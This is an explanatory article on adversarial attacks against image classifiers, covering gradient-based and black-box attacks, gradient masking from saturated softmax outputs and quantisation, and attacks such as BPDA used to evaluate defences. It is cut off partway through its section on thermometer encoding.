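# Gradient masking and the relative strength of gradient-based and black-box adversarial attacks

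## Gradient-based and black-box attacks, and what gradient masking means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces such attacks to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get past linear filters. The term and most of the current literature go back to work on deep neural networks that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. Many defences followed, but few have lasted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that later work quickly showed that most of them had been evaluated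 incorrectly or incompletely.

Gradient masking is a recurring reason that models look more robust than they are. Standard attacks compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, then move the input in the direction where a small change increases the error most. If the gradient is zero, missing or misleading, the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Black-box attacks don't use the model's gradient, so they sometimes succeed in these cases. Whether that makes them stronger than gradient-based attacks depends on what is being compared.

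### The classifier, its loss and the perturbation budget

Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network turns them into ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

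$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax then gives cat a probability of 0.84 and dog 0.11. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, which is about 0.17 here. Training lowers this loss by changing the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises it by changing the image. Some attackers instead lower the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others (here 5 − 3 = 2) and is negative when the model is wrong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues prefer the margin because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input (*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, 2018).

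The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker may move the image, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 therefore lets the attacker shift each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 at once. Many papers rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031. The budget has to be small enough that the true class stays the same. With a budget above half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, which makes a model's errors on it meaningless. Real attackers do not have to respect a norm. Carlini and colleagues call this setting highly limited but defend it because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

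### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from a linear approximation. Close to $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every coordinate moves the full ε in the direction of its own derivative:

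$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the $|g_i|$. It grows with the number of coordinates even though no coordinate moves by more than ε, which is why thousands of invisible changes can add up to a wrong answer. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the ε limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 (on the 0-to-1 scale) its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only locally close to linear, so one step of full size can land where the approximation no longer holds.

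Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any coordinate outside the budget back to the budget's edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. For training on CIFAR-10, it used seven steps with ε = 8 and α = 2.

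In a single step with these settings, the attacker feeds the current image through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to the input to obtain 3,072 partial derivatives, of which only the signs are used. Suppose the red value of some pixel was 100 in the original photograph and is now 107, and its derivative is +0.003. Because the derivative is positive, the attacker adds 2, which gives 109. The budget allows values from 92 to 108, so the projection sets the value to 108. A neighbouring value with a derivative of −4 moves down by 2, just as it would if the derivative were −0.0001. A value whose derivative is exactly zero does not change, and if all 3,072 derivatives are zero at the starting image, the attack never changes the image.

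PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it from others. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated, higher maxima. The conjecture also gives no assurance about a model whose gradients carry no useful information.

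### Adversarial training

The same attacks also serve as a defence. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the network learns and trains it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images; on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

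$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the attack is the inner maximisation and training is the outer minimisation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so every version of adversarial training approximates it with an attack, and the quality of the result depends on the attack chosen. Mądry and colleagues found that training against FGSM at large ε left their networks with no robustness to PGD, and they used PGD for the inner problem instead.

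### What each attacker can compute

PGD needs the model's weights, which an attacker may not have. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers have used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different situations, and they recommend listing what the attacker can see. Four cases cover most of the literature.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | Typical attack |
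|---|---|---|
| The weights and the full defence | Outputs and gradients at any input, without limit | FGSM, PGD |
| Queries that return scores | The loss at chosen inputs, and from differences between nearby inputs an estimate of the gradient | Score-based |
| Queries that return only the label | Whether a chosen input lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary | Decision-based |
| A substitute model | Exact gradients, but of a different model | Transfer |

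The rows overlap in practice. For example, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used label queries to train their substitute model in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They considered label access the realistic case for a remotely hosted model, since attackers see labels more often than probabilities.

The table does not include secrecy about the defence's design. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which an evaluator assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, except perhaps for a small, replaceable secret such as a key. For a randomised defence, the evaluator assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the model's next draw.

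### Attackers and algorithms

"Black-box" can describe an attacker who lacks the model's weights or an algorithm that doesn't use gradients. This ambiguity makes two different claims sound alike, but only one of them is always true.

The first concerns attackers. Someone who holds the weights can load the model on their own machine and query it as often as they like. They can ignore the gradients, read only scores or labels, or train a substitute. Every black-box algorithm is therefore open to a white-box attacker. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of algorithms that a black-box attacker can run and $\mathcal{W}$ the set for a white-box attacker, then $\mathcal{B} \subset \mathcal{W}$, and

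$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{W}} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{B}} \text{accuracy}(a).$$

On any model, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. So, as Carlini and colleagues say, a model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The second claim, that a particular gradient-based algorithm such as PGD beats a particular black-box algorithm, is empirical. It usually holds, because one backward pass gives the attacker the sensitivity of the loss to each of the 3,072 coordinates, while one score query returns ten numbers about a single image. But the gradient describes only an infinitesimal region around the current image. Uesato and colleagues point out that gradient-free methods measure how the output changes over finite distances, which can be more useful when the loss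 surface is jagged or flat.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example. It tested a one-step attack closely related to FGSM on versions of Inception v3, a large image classifier. On the ordinary version, the attack caused errors on 69.6% of 10,000 test images when computed from the model's own gradients, and on 43.8% when computed on a different network, Inception v4, and then transferred. On a version that had undergone one-step adversarial training, the transferred attack did better, causing errors on 36.3% of images compared with 26.6% for the attack using the model's own gradients. An attacker with the target's weights could also have downloaded Inception v4 and reached 36.3%, so white-box access was no disadvantage. The one-step attack on the model's own gradients was a poor choice for this model, which other researchers had already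 found vulnerable to attacks with more steps.

The literature often treats two separate claims as one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), for example, describes black-box attacks as a subset of white-box attacks and says that white-box attacks should outperform them. The first claim is true by definition, but the second is an expectation about the algorithms in use. More careful versions add an exception. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) expects white-box attacks to win unless something, such as masking, has made the gradients unreliable. This exception makes the comparison useful for detecting masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), the black-box attack SPSA, which estimates gradients from differences in the model's output, did worse than PGD on every type of model but one, and the paper concludes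 that this type masks its gradients.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. No attack checks every perturbation. PGD follows one path through the permitted region, or a few dozen with restarts, and an image counts as robust if none of them ends in an error, even if there is an adversarial example elsewhere in the region. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

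The measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network depended on the choice of attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights and perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Only the lowest of these three accuracies under attack is a serious estimate of robustness, and it is still an upper bound.

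Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image, which further lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. If two attacks each break 30 images out of 100 and no image falls to both, the measured accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under the pair. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists around a given image, and such proofs mostly work for networks designed with the proof in mind.

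Uesato and colleagues gave the gap between the measured and the true figure a name. The true adversarial risk of a model with weights θ is its expected loss at the worst point of each neighbourhood $N_\varepsilon(x)$, the set of inputs within ε of $x$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\right].$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ the loss on one input. An evaluation measures something else, the expected loss at whatever point a chosen attack $f$ happens to find:

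$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\right].$$

The model's obscurity to the attack $f$ is the difference $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, obscurity is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy.

Accuracy on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of accuracy over all inputs. Risk measured under an attack, however, is a downward-biased estimate of the true adversarial risk, and a larger test set does not remove the bias.

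Obscurity can't be computed directly because it depends on the true risk, which is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet defence that denoises images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% under the attacks in its original evaluation and 0% under theirs. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the bound is exact here, and obscurity was 75 percentage points. The attacks of Uesato and colleagues barely changed the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which started at 47%.

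Obscurity is always relative to a particular attack. That network's obscurity is at least 10.3 points to FGSM (56.1% minus 45.8%) and at least 4.2 points to seven-step PGD. Neither gap necessarily involves gradient masking, because an attack that stops after too few steps misses adversarial examples on any model. Masking is the special case in which the gradients themselves cause the gap, and more steps of the same attack may not close it.

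Uesato and colleagues conclude from the definition that, although it is very hard to say in advance whether a new model has adversarial examples, it is much easier to say whether the planned evaluation would detect them if they existed. One can often tell from the design of the defence.

### From gradient masking to obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradients. They argued that such defences hide the directions in which a model is sensitive but don't remove the sensitivity, so an attacker can still find those directions by other means. They tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around the training points. At every distillation setting they tried, FGSM failed when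 computed on the distilled network and succeeded when computed on their substitute. The results were similar for a network adversarially trained with small perturbations. FGSM fooled it 10.12% of the time when computed on its own gradients and 38.54% of the time when computed on the substitute.

Tramèr and colleagues explained how adversarial training can have this effect. When a one-step attack replaces the inner maximisation, a network can achieve a low training loss either by being robust or by having a loss surface so curved around the data points that a single gradient step produces only weak examples, which are easy to classify. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes, because the weights determine both how strong the attack is and how well the network resists it. Gradient masking can therefore arise during training without the designers intending it.

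Athalye and colleagues used the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguished three types and gave a way to attack each. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. The attacker can replace the offending layer with a smooth approximation on the backward pass (BPDA). Stochastic gradients arise when a defence randomises the network or its input, so that the gradient for one random draw is a poor estimate of the average gradient. In this case the attacker can average over the randomness (EOT). Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, typically in a defence that runs a neural network many times in a loop before classifying the input. The attacker can use a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

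Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: three on shattered gradients, two on stochastic ones and two on vanishing or exploding ones. The new attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the defence's stated threat model. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the one partially circumvented. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level. The PGD version kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The other, which trained on examples from an earlier model together with one-step attacks, kept 15% at half that ε.

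Gradient masking can also occur in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, reports gradients of exactly zero in trained networks and attributes them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic when a model's confidence in one class reaches its maximum.

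## Zero gradients from saturated outputs

The zero gradients in the ballot classifiers arise at the last step of the computation, where softmax turns logits into probabilities. Inserting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\ln p_y = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y,$$

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y].$$

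The last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other, so the derivative is simply the probability minus the label. For the cat photograph with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, it is −0.16 for cat, +0.11 for dog and about +0.006 for each of the others. Backpropagation then uses these ten numbers to weight the gradients of the logits themselves:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \left(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\right) \nabla_x z_i.$$

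As the model becomes more confident in the right answer, all ten weights shrink towards zero, even if the logits still depend strongly on the image. An output is saturated when these weights are close to zero.

### Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. If class 1 is the true class and $g = z_1 - z_2$, then $p_2 = 1/(1+e^{g})$, and the two weights are $-p_2$ and $+p_2$. In exact arithmetic, they are never zero. But neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ less than 1. At a gap of 20, $p_1$ is only $2 \times 10^{-9}$ below 1, so the computer stores it as 1, and the weight $p_1 - 1$ is exactly 0.

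The other weight, $p_2$, stays nonzero at larger gaps because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near zero. The smallest positive one is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so $p_2$ also rounds to 0 once the gap exceeds about 104. Some hardware and software treat positive numbers below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ as zero, which lowers the threshold to about 87.

| Gap $z_1 - z_2$ | Weight on the true class | Weight on the other class |
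|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 105 | 0 | 0 |

PGD can still work at a gap of 20, because it uses only the sign of each derivative. If $z_2$ rises by 0.1 for each unit added to some pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and PGD still moves the pixel by a full step. An attack whose steps were proportional to the gradient would hardly change the pixel. Rounding does weaken PGD, because the step now ignores the gradient of $z_1$ and follows only that of $z_2$. At a gap of 105 every derivative is exactly zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

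Saturation also hinders a black-box attacker who receives only probabilities. If the model returns exactly 1 and 0 for an image and for every nearby image the attacker tries, the differences between those scores are zero too. An attacker with the weights can differentiate the logits instead of the softmax output, so saturation is a poor reason to abandon gradients.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which the previous section described as shrinking gradients around the training points, produces very large logit gaps. Distillation began as a way to transfer what a large model or an ensemble has learned to a smaller network. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others turned it into a defence. It relies on a softmax with a temperature $T$:

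$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the output probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at, say, $T = 100$ and records its probabilities for every training image. The network might give one handwritten digit 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at $T = 100$, and uses it at $T = 1$.

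*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that the designers had shown that raising the temperature makes the outputs less sensitive to the input, in inverse proportion to $T$. That holds if the logits stay the same size, but training enlarges them. The logits are divided by 100 during training, so the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger to fit its labels, and at $T = 1$ they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the cat photograph's logits of 5 and 3 became 500 and 300, the gap of 200 would be far more than enough to make every weight zero.

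Existing attacks failed against defensive distillation. Papernot's own attack, which switches pixels fully on or off until the model predicts a chosen target class, succeeded 0.45% of the time at $T = 100$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM. Gradients of exactly zero would explain that result, since a tiny but nonzero gradient would not stop FGSM.

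Carlini and Wagner found that Papernot's attack fails on a distilled network whether it differentiates the logits or the probabilities. The published version used the logits and treated all changes in them as equally important. But a logit that moves from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while a fall in the largest logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Distillation magnifies the logits, which makes this problem much worse. Papernot and his co-authors told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities when attacking distilled networks, but the gradients of those probabilities vanish.

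Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying softmax, then computing gradients of the result. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the rescaled network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. Their attack made the distilled network predict the chosen class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't prove that distillation makes a network weaker, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

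### Losses on the logits

Rescaling works well when the attacker knows what inflated the logits and by how much. A more general remedy is to leave softmax out of the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three attacks on this idea, one each for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For a target class $t$, the attacker looks for a small perturbation that also lowers

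$$f(x) = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before the attacker stops pushing. Until then, the weight is +1 on the leading rival and −1 on the target, whatever the model's confidence. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images, for distilled and undistilled networks alike, whereas distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network.

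The designers of distillation later published an extension that dealt with its numerical instabilities, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). But *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simpler attack than these, a targeted relative of FGSM called TGSM, is enough to defeat the original defence. The gradient formula suggests why. An attacker who lowers $-\ln p_t$ for a wrong class $t$, instead of raising $-\ln p_y$ for the true one, gets a weight of $p_t - 1$ on the target. When the model is confident in the true class, this weight is close to −1. The targeted gradient is therefore large where the untargeted one vanishes, provided that the software computes the logarithm directly from the logits and not from a probability it has already rounded to zero.

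For an untargeted attack, the margin loss is $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks whose main parts Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, uses a variant called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The cat photograph scores $(3-5)/(5-0) = -0.4$, and it still scores −0.4 if every logit is 100 times larger, so a defence can't change this loss by scaling up its logits. The plain margin is multiplied by 100, but the signs of its gradient stay the same, so a sign-based attack takes the same steps.

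### The ballot classifiers

Saturation also happens without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* studied networks that decide whether the bubble beside a candidate's name is blank or filled in, with a dishonest ballot printer as the attacker. None of these networks is used in real voting machines. The researchers trained each design on one set of plain bubbles and on another that added artificial borderline marks, then attacked plain bubbles the network had classified correctly.

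They first ran PGD at ε = 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) and counted how often the gradient was zero. On ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained on plain bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. On a three-layer network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the 500 blank ones. On a linear classifier, it was never zero. A random start did not reliably fix the problem, because zeros were frequent enough to recur later in the attack.

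To find the cause, the researchers worked through the last layer of ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-16}$ and left a usable gradient. The other had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its gradient was zero. Its logits differ by 97.8, which is between the two thresholds of 87 and 104, so the computation had probably treated very small numbers as zero. The researchers suspect that a shorter number format, which PyTorch uses by default on Nvidia chips, contributes to the problem, though zeros also occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They did not test 64-bit numbers, which would move the threshold to a gap of roughly 745.

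The task probably contributes to such gaps. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, and the researchers trained ResNet-20 without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

At ε = 255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. With cross-entropy loss, ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks kept 16.6% accuracy under both PGD and a variant with momentum, and 64.4% under APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with an automatic step size. When trained on plain bubbles alone, the network kept 100% accuracy under all three attacks. FGSM reduced this network's accuracy to 0%, which is hard to reconcile with zero gradients at every starting image. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

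They then replaced the loss with the numerator of DLR, which is the plain margin loss, because the full DLR is undefined for two classes, where there is no third logit. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under APGD with each loss.

| Training images | Loss | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 | ε = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain bubbles | Margin | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
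| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The linear classifier, which had no zero gradients, gave identical results under both losses. This supports the diagnosis of gradient masking, because a loss that was simply stronger should have improved the attack on the linear classifier too. Masking made both versions of ResNet-20 look more robust than they were, but their actual robustness differed greatly. The version trained with borderline marks had no robustness even at ε = 4, while the version trained on plain bubbles withstood small changes.

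Changing the loss was enough because the logits still had useful gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a CIFAR-10 classifier for which changing the loss was not enough. They checked for numerical anomalies, but AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including those using the DLR loss, still left the classifier at about 75% accuracy. An attack that replaced the gradient of one component reduced its accuracy to 0%.

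### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss has a weakness of its own. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit $z_{\max}$ and one that lowers the true logit $z_y$:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x (-z_y).$$

The two parts of the loss can point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input $x = 0$ that the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the true logit quickly at first, and moving left slowly raises the wrong one. The first effect is larger, so a gradient attack goes right and ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2. The attack fails because one part of the loss outweighs the part that would have led to an error, even though no gradient is zero or wrongly computed.

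Ma and colleagues measure the effect in a real network by taking the input coordinates where the two parts have opposite signs and grouping them by which part is larger. They add up the absolute gradient of the margin loss in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means that neither part dominates.

For the first 20 of its 100 steps, their Margin Decomposition attack uses only one part of the margin, either raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$, and it alternates between the two across restarts. It uses the full margin for the other 80 steps. Each stage starts with a step size of 2ε and gradually reduces it, which helps the attack leave flat regions. They tested the attack on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8, and it brought the accuracy of six of them more than 2 percentage points lower than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. The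 table shows standard adversarial training and the four variants with the largest imbalance.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin loss | APGD, DLR | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 44.7% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 45.1% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 69.6% | 51.8% | 42.2% |
| Bilateral | 61.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 39.4% |
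| Sensible | 60.6% | 60.7% | 50.5% | 39.9% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss did not strengthen the attack on the four variants. Both losses contain the term $-z_y$, which dominated in these models, and attacking $z_{\max}$ alone worked better than attacking the full margin. Extra computation also helped little. On a sample of 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy under attack only from 72.5% to 70.7%.

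Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, a training method that moves some of the label's probability from the true class to the others. It pushes the wrong classes' logits towards a common value, which flattens their gradients. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%. Accuracy under Margin Decomposition, a stronger attack, went from 44.7% to 44.5%, so the apparent gain came entirely from PGD's weakness against the smoothed model.

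Black-box attacks can have the same problem because they also need a loss. SPSA, which estimates gradients from score differences, did no better than PGD on the four variants and fooled the adversarial interpolation model on 24.8% of images. The two-stage loss of Margin Decomposition raised SPSA's success rate on that model to 40.3%. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, since PGD beat FGSM on all four models and reached 100% success with an unlimited budget.

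Targeting each wrong class separately finds still more adversarial examples. With DLR, this lowered the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 37.5%, compared with 45.1% under untargeted Margin Decomposition. AutoAttack includes such an attack, and on all 17 models its result was within half a percentage point of the ensemble that Ma and colleagues built around their own method.

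## Non-differentiable and quantised models

Changing the loss helps only if its gradient can reach the pixels. A step function is constant between its jumps, so its derivative is zero there, and it has no derivative at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so if every path from image to output passes through a step function, the whole gradient is zero. Rounding is the most common example. Some defences round pixel values to remove perturbations, and engineers round the numbers inside a network so that it runs on small devices.

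### A 3-bit pixel

Suppose a defence stores each colour value in three bits instead of eight. For a value $v$ between 0 and 1, it computes

$$q(v) = \frac{\operatorname{round}(7v)}{7}.$$

This leaves eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart, or about 36 on the 0-to-255 scale. The thresholds at which $q$ jumps are also 1/7 apart. An attacker with ε = 8/255 can push a value to another level if it lies within 8/255 of a threshold on either side. If the values are evenly spread, the share of interior pixels (those with a threshold both above and below them) for which this is possible is

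$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1/7} = 14 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.44.$$

The gradient is zero for these 44% of pixels and for the other 56% alike.

A colour value of 132, for example, rounds to the level at 146. Lowering it by 5 takes it past the threshold at 127.5, so it rounds to 109 instead and the network receives a change of 36. A value of 145 is near the middle of its step, so no change of 8 or less has any effect. Rounding erases some perturbations and magnifies others. PGD can't exploit the difference, because it gets a derivative of zero in both cases and moves neither pixel.

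### The straight-through estimator and BPDA

The two effects cancel over many pixels. Raising every value by 8 moves about 22% of them across a threshold and changes each of those by 36, so the average change after rounding is still 8. The staircase therefore has an average slope of 1, the same as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

The straight-through estimator uses this fact. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for training networks with discrete units, and Athalye and colleagues turned it into an attack. If a defence applies a preprocessor $g$ with $g(x) \approx x$ before a classifier $f$, the attacker approximates the gradient at the current image $\hat{x}$ by

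$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker rounds the current image, feeds the result through the network and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each value in the rounded image. The attacker uses these derivatives to take a PGD step from the unrounded image, then repeats the process. If the loss rises when the pixel at 132 gets darker, a step size of 2 moves the pixel to 130, then 128, then 126. Its rounded value stays the same for the first two steps and changes on the third, when the pixel crosses the threshold.

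Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) extends the idea to any layer. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer, runs the true layer on the forward pass, and uses the smooth function's derivative on the backward pass. BPDA can also be applied to a differentiable layer whose own gradient is not useful.

Using the stand-in on both passes would be a transfer attack from a smoothed copy of the model. Every later layer would receive values that the true model never produces, and the loss would be the smoothed copy's. BPDA keeps the true layer on the forward pass, so the attacker differentiates the later layers at the values they actually take, and each iteration starts from the real model's response to the last step. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative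 model before classifying it, and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break the local linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value $x$ by a list of $l$ binary digits:

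$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers knew ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on such digits, so they built an iterative attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), and used it to test the defence and to train networks adversarially.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues chose the stand-in

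$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

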